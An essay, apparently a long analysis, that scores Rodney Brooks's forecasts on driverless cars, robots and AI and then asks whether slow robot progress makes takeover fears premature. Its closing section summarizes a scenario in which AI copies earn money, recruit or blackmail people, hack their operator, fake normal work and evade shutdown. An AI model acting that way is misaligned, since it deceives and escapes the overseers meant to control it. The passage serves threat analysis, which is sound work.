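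The bigger problem is that the forecast was for something "beyond" deep learning, and LLMs are deep learning. Brooks himself wrote in May 2025 that generative AI relies on it, and in January 2026 he described LLMs as built on the same sort of networks with many more layers. Read literally, the forecast hasn't come true yet, though it runs until the end of 2027.

Brooks's best defense is a reply he wrote in January 2018. A reader named Yann had objected that the general idea behind deep learning wasn't going away, and compared it to the heat engine, which outlasted the steam engine. Brooks answered that he hadn't meant it would go away. He expected the hype to move to a new "poster child", which applicants to graduate school would mention more often than deep learning. LLMs easily fit that description, so he deserves credit for predicting a new craze. But at about the same time he told Ford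 that something would come along to replace deep learning, and nothing has.

Brooks also failed to recognize the next big thing in AI when it appeared. OpenAI released GPT-3, a direct ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020. In January 2021 Brooks still saw no real candidates for the next big thing. He called GPT-3 one of the year's "overhyped stupidities", compared it to a Ouija board and wrote that its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. A reader asked him to consider that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without specific training and that such models improved as they grew. The reader's point proved more useful, because developers got from GPT-3 to today's systems partly by making the models larger.

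In the same scorecard, Brooks claimed success for his forecast that by 2020 the popular press would start declaring the era of deep learning over. He cited an article in The Economist about people starting to understand AI's limitations. A strict judge would mark the forecast wrong, because the article described limits and didn't declare the era over. Such a declaration in 2020 would soon have proved mistaken.

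Brooks made his worst forecast about AI in the text below his prediction table. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things that people can do, and that it would be "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning systems built for one job. Within about five years, millions of people were using a single program to translate letters, write code and explain their homework. Brooks never gave this forecast a date or a color, so it isn't included in his score.

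### A machine that remembers

Brooks predicted that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns. He expected it to spread quickly because households already had smart speakers. In January 2024 he judged that ChatGPT met half of this description, because it could talk without falling into recognizable patterns but had no memory beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he wrote that he had been too optimistic.

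Brooks may be judging himself too harshly. OpenAI started giving ChatGPT a memory in 2024, and in 2025 let it draw on a user's earlier conversations. Features like this generally store notes or old conversations outside the neural network and add the relevant parts to the model's input, without changing the model itself. Still, an assistant that can use in June what somebody told it in March has long-term context in the ordinary sense, and this ability arrived on the date he gave.

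Brooks rejects this partly because he has raised the standard. In January 2026 he wanted an agent that "talks like it understands the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". He also thought it would need something like a person's memory of events, and probably a model that keeps updating itself. His 2018 forecast included none of these requirements. Someone might instead dispute the half of the forecast he gave ChatGPT credit for, since chatbots have verbal habits that regular users learn to spot.

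### The mouse, the dog and the six-year-old

In 2018 Brooks wrote that he would need a whole new blog post to explain his forecast about a mouse, and in January 2026 that note was still his only comment beside it. His interview with Ford gives a better idea of what he meant. He called an AI program "an idiot savant living in a sea of now" and complained that no AI system had any memory of experience, made gradual progress toward long-term goals, or knew that today was a different day from yesterday, except as a number on a calendar.

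Some of this description is out of date. An AI agent can now keep notes, work toward a goal for many hours and resume the next day where it left off. It is unclear whether that amounts to an ongoing existence, since somebody has to start the agent and it does nothing outside the task. "The level of a mouse" is also unclear, because an AI agent is far better than any mouse at mathematics and far worse at finding food in a field. If a company claims in 2029 to have met Brooks's description, nobody will be able to prove it right or wrong.

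Brooks hasn't always kept to the date in his forecast either. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that he said machines would be only as smart as a mouse by 2029. Taken literally, that is a year earlier than the forecast allows, though he probably meant it as an upper limit.

Brooks's forecast about a dog-like robot depends on the word "seems". A reader named Tony argued in 2018 that the word lets developers take shortcuts, and that people might have a pet-like experience with a robot within five years. He thought hands were the harder problem, since dogs evolved long before any animal could handle objects as people do. Brooks replied that dogs are amazingly dexterous with their paws and mouths, and that engineers would probably put more effort into robot hands than into "dogness". A survey of dog owners could test whether a robot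 seems faithful and attentive, but Brooks hasn't said he would accept that test.

The forecast about a six-year-old is even harder to test, because it requires the robot to have a "real" idea of its own existence or of other people. A language model connected to a robot can talk about itself and about what other people believe. Brooks would presumably reply that it is only producing likely words. If no behavior could persuade him that the idea is real, nothing that happens before 2050 could prove the forecast wrong.

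### Brooks's date for AGI

For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford asked each person he interviewed to name the year by which there would be at least a 50 percent chance of AGI. Five declined and 18 gave a guess. The earliest guesses were 2029, 2036 and 2038. Only Brooks and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil let him publish their names with their dates. Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200.

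The average was 2099, according to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* (2019), but several people thought AGI might arrive within 20 years. Brooks pulled the average up a little. His guess was 182 years away and the average was 81, so without him it would have been

(18 × 81 − 182) ÷ 17 ≈ 75 years

which gives 2093. The following May, Brooks (2019), in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, wrote that he wished he had said 2300, and that he was using that date in his talks.

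Brooks supported this in the same post by arguing that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive a car, so fully self-driving cars ought to come before AGI or at the same time. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off, and probably much further.

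This doesn't follow, because Urmson was estimating how long engineers would take to develop and introduce driverless cars with their 2019 methods. If AGI arrived first by another route, it could learn to drive, and driverless cars would come sooner than he expected. A reader also pointed out that Urmson was describing a gradual spread and expected the first small services within five years. The time needed to replace a country's cars is very weak evidence of when a machine will be able to drive one.

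If the chance were the same every year, Brooks's original date would put the probability of AGI by 2030 at

1 − 0.5^(12/182) ≈ 4.5 percent

AGI in 2030 would be strong evidence against Brooks but wouldn't strictly prove him wrong. If AGI means an AI that can do most intellectual tasks, his date of 2200 already looks much too late, given what AI can do eight years after he gave it. He can still defend the date by defining AGI as an independent being with an ongoing existence, but then the date doesn't answer people who worry about what AI could do without being one.

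### Coding jobs and scientists

In January 2025 Brooks said the world was "not on the verge" of several things, including eliminating coding as a job and replacing scientists with AI programs. He said people's tasks might shift but their jobs weren't going away.

Brooks had a good precedent for his skepticism. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Brooks wrote in 2025 that the world needed more radiologists than ever. Radiologists use deep learning to spot things they might miss, but they also have to work out what is causing an anomaly.

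AI has since done far more of the scientific work than Brooks expected. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the company's AI, Claude, found the proof. Alpöge guided the approach, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

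This weakens the reasons Brooks gave in 2025. He wrote that LLMs are often "essentially looking up the question in the weights", meaning they reproduce answers from their training text. But Claude can't have looked up a proof that nobody had written. He also argued that people can't trust a program that just picks likely next words. But Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude. Programmers can similarly check code by running tests, though tests catch only some mistakes.

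OpenAI published figures on more ordinary research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still employed human researchers, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

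AI can do someone's tasks without replacing them. A researcher also chooses the problem, notices when a result looks wrong and takes responsibility for it. Epoch AI found in November that no model met the standard it would expect of an employee. But AI can reduce the number of jobs without doing all of anyone's work. If AI did half of every programmer's work, each programmer could produce twice as much, and the number of programmers would stay the same only if employers wanted twice as much software.

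So far there's little sign of a general collapse in employment, though the surveys of firms described earlier don't count programmers separately. Students seem worried. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reported that undergraduate enrollment in computing dropped by more than 12 percent that fall. This shows what students expect, which may not match what happens to programmers.

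Brooks was right in January 2025 that neither job was about to disappear. By January 2026 he had started to revise his view of coding, and he praised "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called programming a "narrow" field. He never said how many years "on the verge" covers, so his statement becomes harder to score as the tools improve.

### The forecasts for 2036

Three of the five forecasts that Brooks made in 2025 for the decade to 1 January 2036 are about robots and AI.

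Brooks expects the dexterity of humanoids in real use to remain "pathetic" next to human hands. In January 2026 he added that it might still "improve markedly", which makes this half of the forecast even harder to prove wrong. A fair test of "pathetic" would be whether a robot that is on sale can do nearly all the everyday jobs in Benjie Holson's humanoid Olympics about as quickly and reliably as a person. If it could, the description would no longer be accurate.

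He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to stand beside "without new types of mechanical systems". This prediction would be wrong if a company sold a full-size walking robot of today's basic design and years of accident records showed it was safe around people. But a safe robot will probably have different legs or motors, and Brooks could then say that these were the new mechanical systems he meant.

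His forecast about "neural computation" concerns the artificial neurons inside deep learning. Each one multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a threshold, and passes the total through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + a₀)

For example, with inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a threshold a₀ of −0.3, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3. The simplest version outputs +1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one, so here the output is +1. Researchers had developed this model by 1960, and Brooks considers it extraordinarily primitive compared with what neuroscientists now know about real neurons.

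Brooks thinks there is a huge financial incentive to replace it, because training a leading model costs billions of dollars and its weights are too large for a phone's memory. He predicts that academics will have several promising alternatives by 2036 but no clear winner.

By Brooks's own account, the design behind LLMs went from its first paper to the next big thing in less than six years. It was an easier change than replacing artificial neurons would be, because it kept them and arranged them differently. Still, its quick rise makes his ten-year minimum for success look less certain than he suggests.

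Brooks's forecast about LLMs has two parts. The first is that companies will compete over the machinery that keeps the models "boxed in". This is very likely to come true, and the Lean proof checker is already a good example of the kind of machinery he wants. The forecast would fail only if models became so reliable that companies stopped using outside checks.

He also predicts that the key to deploying LLMs without annoying or dangerous results will be models "that can explain which data led to what outputs". In January 2026 he treated the web links in Google's Gemini as a step toward this. But a linked page may support an answer without being the training data that led the model to produce it. If companies are running hospitals' records and banks' software on LLMs in 2035 and still can't trace an answer to its training data, this part of the forecast will have failed, unless Brooks counts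 links as enough.

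## How good is the record compared with other forecasters?

Brooks's tables on cars and on robotics and AI contain 39 dates, and by July 2026 he had settled 23 of them. He marked 19 right and three wrong, and put one, about a driverless taxi that stops anywhere, in his "hemming and hawing" category. Without that one, his score is 19 out of 22, or 86 percent.

### Counting the forecasts twice

A stricter count goes by what Brooks wrote in 2018 and ignores his later comments. It needs four rules:

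- A NET ("no earlier than") forecast is right if the event he described hadn't happened before the stated year.
- A BY forecast is right if the event happened by the end of the stated year.
- Dates that fall due after January 2027 stay open, even if the outcome looks likely.
- A forecast gets no score if it was already true when he posted it, or if it has no clear test.

The table gives both counts, with cars and robots kept apart from software and minds.

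| Forecasts | Who counts | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and robots (14 dates) | Brooks | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| | Strict count | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Software and minds (9 dates) | Brooks | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| | Strict count | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| All 23 dates | Brooks | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| | Strict count | 11 | 2 | 10 |

The two counts agree on ten dates and differ on these 13:

| Forecast | Date | Brooks | Strict count |
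|---|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Too optimistic | Right: it didn't come early |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in a limited area | NET 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Wrong: Waymo had them by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 big cities | NET 2028 | Right | Open |
| A robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Right | Open |
| A robot in service that brings packages inside the front door | NET 2028 | Right | Open |
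| Academics grumble about deep learning | BY 2017 | Right | No score: already true |
| The popular press says the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right | Wrong: the article he cited only described limits |
| Investors want more than deep learning | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | No score: no clear test |
| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Both right | No score: no clear test |
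| The press and researchers move past the Turing test | NET 2022 | Right | No score: no clear test |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Lab demonstration NET 2023, in service 2025 | Right, then too optimistic | No score: no clear test |

Brooks's success rate hardly changes under the strict count, with 11 of 13 forecasts right, or 85 percent. But that count leaves only two scorable forecasts about software, one right and one wrong, and both are about what journalists would write. We can therefore learn almost nothing from his record about his judgment of AI software, though it is good evidence about his judgment of cars and robots.

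The strict count sometimes gives Brooks a better score than he gives himself. He marked down his forecast about the freeway lane because nobody ever built one, and an outsider could reasonably agree. But applying that standard consistently would also mean marking down his forecast about closely spaced cars in such a lane, and probably the one about the garage where cars park themselves.

### A rival who always says "not yet"

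Brooks introduced his 2018 list by remarking that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to catch on after someone has demonstrated it. That suggests the simple rule that every promised technology arrives late. Somebody who knew nothing about robots could have applied this rule to the 13 scorable forecasts by saying each time that the event wouldn't happen before Brooks's date.

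On the 11 NET forecasts, this person would have given the same answers as Brooks and gotten ten right. On the two BY forecasts, they would have been wrong about the technical press, which did report on the limits of deep learning by 2018, and right about the popular press. Their total would be 11 out of 13, the same as Brooks's.

The comparison is a little unfair to Brooks because his rival uses his dates. In choosing them, Brooks also made a claim about how late each technology would be, and a later date makes a NET ("no earlier than") forecast bolder. But he could have been much bolder, since at least seven of his ten successful forecasts about cars and robots, including the lanes, the garage and the two laboratory demonstrations of robots, would still have been right if he had written NET 2027.

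A claim about how late a technology will be is best tested when it arrives, and among the scorable forecasts, only the two kinds of driverless taxi have clearly arrived. Brooks's date for the limited service was right to the year, but his date for the flexible one was about eight years off. The simple rule did better on the flexible service, because carmakers had promised full autonomy from 2017 onward and Waymo's service was late by that standard. But the rule would not have helped a San Francisco taxi driver in 2018 judge how long the job was safe, and Brooks's date would have misled the driver.

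Gwern, a writer on AI, made a similar point in a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025). He wrote that a rock with "nothing in AI ever works" written on it could now replace Brooks's reviews. The joke is not quite fair, since Brooks had predicted that something big would emerge in AI. Another commenter, Denzel, argued that the NET dates look timid only if people forget what executives were promising in 2017. This is a good defense, because anyone could have followed the rule that year, and companies with billions of dollars at stake didn't.

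### How long-range forecasts usually turn out

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study by the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tested whether forecasts tend to be too early. It checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast succeeded if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the predicted waiting time, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If a forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to happen within that range.

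Forecasts that looked further ahead were about as accurate. They succeeded 34 percent of the time at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond 20 years. An earlier study by the same group, however, found that technology forecasts got worse beyond ten years.

The method mattered more:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in numbers | 80 | 48 percent |
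| Extending trends without numbers | 37 | 41 percent |
| Models | 109 | 38 percent |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30 percent |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16 percent |

The study doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that all the methods beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21 percent of the time. Its test could only detect a method that was clearly worse than guessing, and the experts scored slightly below 21 percent. Their low score comes almost entirely from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so it isn't a fair measure of experts in general.

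Among the events that did happen, about as many came early as late. This is weak evidence against the rule that everything is late, because it leaves out events that hadn't happened. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the final sample had come true. Some of the other 187 were about things like population and economic growth, so they weren't all failed inventions. Of the experts' 58 forecasts in that sample, 19 had come true, on average six years sooner than the experts expected, but that average leaves out the other 39.

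Brooks's car forecasts have had similar results. The flexible taxi arrived early, and the special lanes haven't appeared. But his 85 percent isn't comparable with the 37 percent that Mullins found for technology forecasts, because most of his dates are the earliest he thought something could happen. If he had meant 2032 as the actual year for the flexible taxi, Mullins would have allowed an error of about four years, and the forecast would have failed. His freeway lane forecast would also have failed if he had meant its date that way.

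Dan Luu, an engineer who blogs about technology, instead graded individual forecasters, starting with people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. He found that they had done badly. Ray Kurzweil was right 7 percent of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. The worst forecasters tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and they rarely examined their past mistakes.

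For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as having done well. The programmer Steve Yegge was right half the time, thanks to deep knowledge of his industry. The economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect record, mostly because he made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones. Luu chose these cases from memory, so they are weak evidence about what makes a good forecaster, but Brooks resembles both men in that he knows robots extremely well and usually takes the cautious side against other people's bold claims.

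Brooks also knows that his expertise has limits. In January 2026 he said that his 2018 predictions had almost included a forecast of when Bitcoin, then trading above $12,000, would fall to $200. He left it out because he had no experience with cryptocurrency prices. He has been less careful with LLMs, where his belief that everything takes decades has started to look like one of the big ideas Luu describes.

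Luu's figures also show how inaccurate self-scoring can be. Kurzweil claimed to have been right 86 percent of the time, the same as Brooks's score, but when Luu checked a list of predictions cited in support of that claim, he got 7 percent. Brooks's score falls by only one point in the strict count, partly because he grades himself far more honestly and partly because his forecasts were easier. His better record on smaller questions doesn't guarantee that he is right about AGI, though, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 now looks much better than Brooks's date of 2200.

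### Forecasts of AI software

The rule that everything is late has worked much less well for AI software. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

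| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
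| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most on both tests, but still much too low. The biggest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

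Todd also suggests a version of the simple rule for company leaders' promises. Someone who assumed that anything promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. So AI companies were late too, but by at most a year. In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks told readers to remember the failed promises about driverless cars whenever they read that LLMs would soon take jobs or that humanoids would soon learn any manual task. That has been good advice about humanoids so far. But anyone who expected AI models to run as late as driverless cars did would have badly underestimated what the models could do.

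Todd's results don't show whether Brooks is a better or worse forecaster than the people in the table, because they cover a year and a half and are mostly about software, while Brooks's dates cover more than eight years and are mostly about machines. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but most of his figures are easy to check.

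Other groups did better than Todd's title implies. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills. They underestimated scores on computer use (60 percent forecast, 72.6 percent actual) and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examined 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, taken not long before Brooks made his list, and judged that overall the researchers had gotten the pace "just right" by the time ChatGPT appeared.

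Forecasters seem to have the most trouble telling progress in AI apart from its consequences. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that people underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd likewise noted that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. These results support Brooks's longstanding claim that research and adoption move at different speeds, though his main mistake was misjudging how fast the research would move.

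### How outsiders judge the scorecards

Press coverage has been favorable. In 2023 Slashdot repeated the claim that the majority of Brooks's predictions "have been spot-on". A year later Hiltzik wrote that skeptics had been "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets. His conclusion was premature, because the order applied only to Cruise.

Forum readers have been harsher. In the 2025 Hacker News discussion, a commenter named sashank_1509 complained that Brooks had defined self-driving so vaguely that nothing Waymo did could meet his standard. Even if the cars needed help only once every 1,000 miles, the commenter argued, Brooks could extrapolate to all the miles Americans drive and get billions of interventions a year. The complaint is fair, because Brooks calls the intervention rate the key metric for the industry but has never said how low it would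 have to be for him to call a car driverless.

Brooks's critics were sometimes as careless with definitions as they thought he was. In calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter named bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering", citing among other examples the safety requirement he had added for home robots. Another reader replied that the original wording already excludes small four-legged robots, because they charge through clutter instead of finding their way around it. Bhelkey also cited California data showing that Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per "disengagement", then learned that this figure leaves out remote assistance.

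In the same thread, a commenter named Strilanc corrected an error that Brooks had missed in his own review. Brooks had written that quantum computers could factor numbers 35 bits long, or up to about 34 billion. Strilanc checked the paper Brooks cited and found that the limit was the number 35. The largest number factored had therefore little more than doubled since 2001, when a quantum computer factored 15, but Brooks had counted 31 doublings. The mistake made the technology look far better than it was, so he can't have made it to help his case for skepticism.

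Several readers wanted Brooks to use a prediction market or a site like Metaculus, where someone else decides whether a forecast came true. That would largely solve the problem of self-scoring. The questions would also need written criteria from the start for judging the outcome, but Brooks would still choose the questions.

Brooks deserves a lot of credit for making such criticism possible. He gave dates when most commentators didn't, and apart from one date that slipped by a year, he has left his 2018 forecasts unchanged so that anyone can recount them. He also admits mistakes that few readers would have noticed. In the 2026 scorecard he wrote that he should have settled the forecast about a delivery robot a year earlier, and he again admitted that he "got suckered" by Tesla's promise that owners would be able to rent out their cars as driverless taxis.

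Brooks's choice of questions affects his record more than his grading does. He wrote the list to respond to what he saw as immense hype, so he picked subjects on which he already thought people expected too much. This was useful in 2018, but it favored cautious answers. The tables also have no forecasts about when a machine would write software, prove a theorem or pass a professional exam, the areas where AI went on to surprise people most.

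## Does slow progress in robots make takeover fears premature?

Brooks's forecasts about robots have held up well, and it is tempting to conclude that an AI takeover must be far off too. A reconstruction of that reasoning has four premises:

1. AI systems can't take over unless they control the physical world.
2. They can't control the physical world without large numbers of capable robots.
3. Such robots are decades away.
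4. It is too early to worry about a danger that is decades away.

If all four claims are true, fear of a takeover is premature. Brooks came close to this reasoning in 2014, when he said a threatening machine would need, among other things, hands or tools better than people's.

### Taking over without robots

The weak point in the argument is the claim that AI systems would need robots. The first premise is hard to deny, since nobody controls human affairs for long without controlling food, electricity and weapons. But presidents and generals control these things by giving orders to other people, and AI systems might do the same.

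Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case in 2022 that AI systems could defeat people without robots. He left aside why the systems would turn against people and asked whether they could win if they did. The systems in his example are no more intelligent than people and have no bodies, but each can do any job that a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. He estimated that the copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

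The copies could earn money by trading or selling their work, then use it to rent servers and hire people. They could recruit other helpers with promises, tricks or blackmail. They could also hack the computers of the company that runs them and fake the signs of normal work. Karnofsky thought they would first need a site where nobody could shut them down, perhaps one that a human ally legally owned, and could build up weapons from there. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could reach Earth only through the internet but would still be dangerous enemies.

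Karnofsky returned to the subject in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). After he joined Anthropic, he discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* whether a takeover would be easy or hard.

AI can already do parts of this, such as finding ways to break into Firefox, but it is less adept at running a business. Binder (2026) wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that watching Claude run a small store is a bit like watching a child run a lemonade stand.

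The number of copies is also uncertain. The median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If each AI worker cost that much, 100 million of them would cost $240 billion a day. The true cost would probably be much lower, because one researcher can keep many agents busy at once. But Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies depends on their being cheap to run, and the first AGI might be expensive.

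Karnofsky's biggest assumption is that the copies would cooperate against people. Different companies and governments will have different AI systems, and some will be guarding against others. Karnofsky accepted that this balance of power is a reasonable answer to many AI horror stories, but he thought it would fail if the systems shared an interest in getting rid of human control. Whether they would share that interest depends on their aims, and slow progress in robot hands isn't evidence about those.

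### An AI that still needs electricians

Brooks's account of factories suggests a good reply to takeover fears, which is that AI still depends on human workers. Software can't rearrange most factories because, as he explained in MIT Technology Review, the order of the steps even in new ones depends on which cable runs to which machine. Power grids need crews to repair lines and replace transformers. The data centers that run AI need spare parts, cooling and a steady supply of new chips from factories full of human workers. An AI that killed all these people would soon lose its electricity.

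Making robots also requires human workers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that the world produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. To make 10 million a year, manufacturers would need roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They would need about 40,000 people to build those factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

Slow progress in robots is a strong reason to doubt that a competent AI would choose to wipe out humanity in the next few years. It is less reassuring about an incompetent AI, which might not realize how much it depends on people. It also doesn't apply to an AI whose goal doesn't require it to survive, or to people who use AI to start a pandemic.

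The argument is much weaker against loss of control. Kings depended on peasants for every meal and still ruled them. An AI that needs electricians can pay them, and most of them would have no reason to ask who was ultimately paying. If they found out, they could cut off the power, but they would have to act together, and their own hospitals and water pumps would lose power too.

Some forecasters estimate the two outcomes separately. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists estimates that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2023. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that time at 46 percent. This leaves at least a 26 percent chance that humanity's future is irreversibly damaged even though most people live through those ten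 years. That figure covers more than takeover and rests on one man's guesses, but an AI's need for human labor does little to rule out such futures.

Slow progress in robots still offers some protection, because a takeover means lasting control, and people have a chance to take control back while an AI depends on human workers. Binder thinks governments have stayed accountable partly because they have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live off oil can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." An AI with enough robots could ignore people too, so it matters a great deal how soon it could have them.

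### How quickly could AI build its own robots?

Brooks's record is good evidence of how fast robots improve when humans do the engineering, but weaker evidence of how fast they would improve if AI could do it.

Forethought, a research group, considered this question in "The Industrial Explosion" (2025). At first, AI would direct human workers, which the group thinks could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. If AI did all the thinking, robot factories using existing physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. That last stage is by far the most speculative, since the only such machines today are living cells.

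Binder reached a similar figure for robot factories from official statistics. He used the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity used to make aluminum. He then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it made everything it needed, including its workers. He found that output could double roughly every year. Today's economy can't grow that fast because new factories are useless without people to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

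The table compares recent robot production, as Denain and Rivière measured it, with Binder's estimates for an automated economy.

| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Humanoids produced per year, 2022–2025 | 6 months, from a tiny base |
| Robot arms produced per year, 2022–2025 | About 8 years |
| Output of an automated economy that reinvests everything | About a year |
| Output of an automated economy that reinvests half | 20 months |
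| Electricity generation during the changeover | About 4 years, then 2 |

Binder assumes no new technology, which makes his estimate cautious in one way. But he assumes that AGI already exists and that an AI able to do every remote job can operate a robot. He admits that current systems aren't close to AGI by his definition, and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job.

Brooks would dispute the claim about operating robots. Binder answers with the example of the split hook, an artificial hand with two rigid fingers worked by a cable. It has no touch sensors, yet amputees farm and weld with it. However, the wearer can feel the cable's pull through the harness and has a lifetime's experience of handling things, which weakens the example. It still supports Binder's view that clever control can make up for a crude gripper in many jobs.

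Binder is also optimistic about costs. He calculates that a $30,000 robot could replace a worker who costs $30 an hour and pay for itself in six weeks:

30,000 ÷ (30 × 24) ≈ 42 days

That assumes the robot does useful work 24 hours a day, which is equivalent to more than four full-time jobs. If it replaced one person who worked 40 hours a week, it would take 25 weeks to pay for itself, not counting repairs and electricity. If the robot worked, that would still be an excellent investment.

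Materials are probably not the main obstacle. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so much higher mining costs would barely slow growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. He estimates that the doubling time would be closer to two years if the economy switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs.

**Testing** is a harder problem, because an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can't make a robot fold laundry a thousand times faster. Suppose the aim is to show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 jobs. By a common rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure mean that the failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. So the developers would need

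3 × 10,000 = 30,000 perfect trials

Large fleets of robots could save a lot of time. At 50 jobs a day, one robot would take 600 days to do 30,000 jobs, but 1,000 robots would take less than a day. Fleets help less with studying wear, because running 1,000 robots for a day doesn't show what happens to a gearbox after three years. Every redesign also means making new parts and testing again.

**Supply** would limit the first few years. A motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six:

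3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Even that would leave no reducers of this type for anything else. Hands with many fingers could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. New factories take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see how much urgency speeds up manufacturing. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with massive government funding. Denain and Rivière thought that if robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible. They assumed that ordinary people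 would manage the expansion and left out robots that help build other robots.

Suppose manufacturers made 10 million humanoids in 2031 and doubled production every year after that. After *n* years they would have made

10 million × (2ⁿ − 1)

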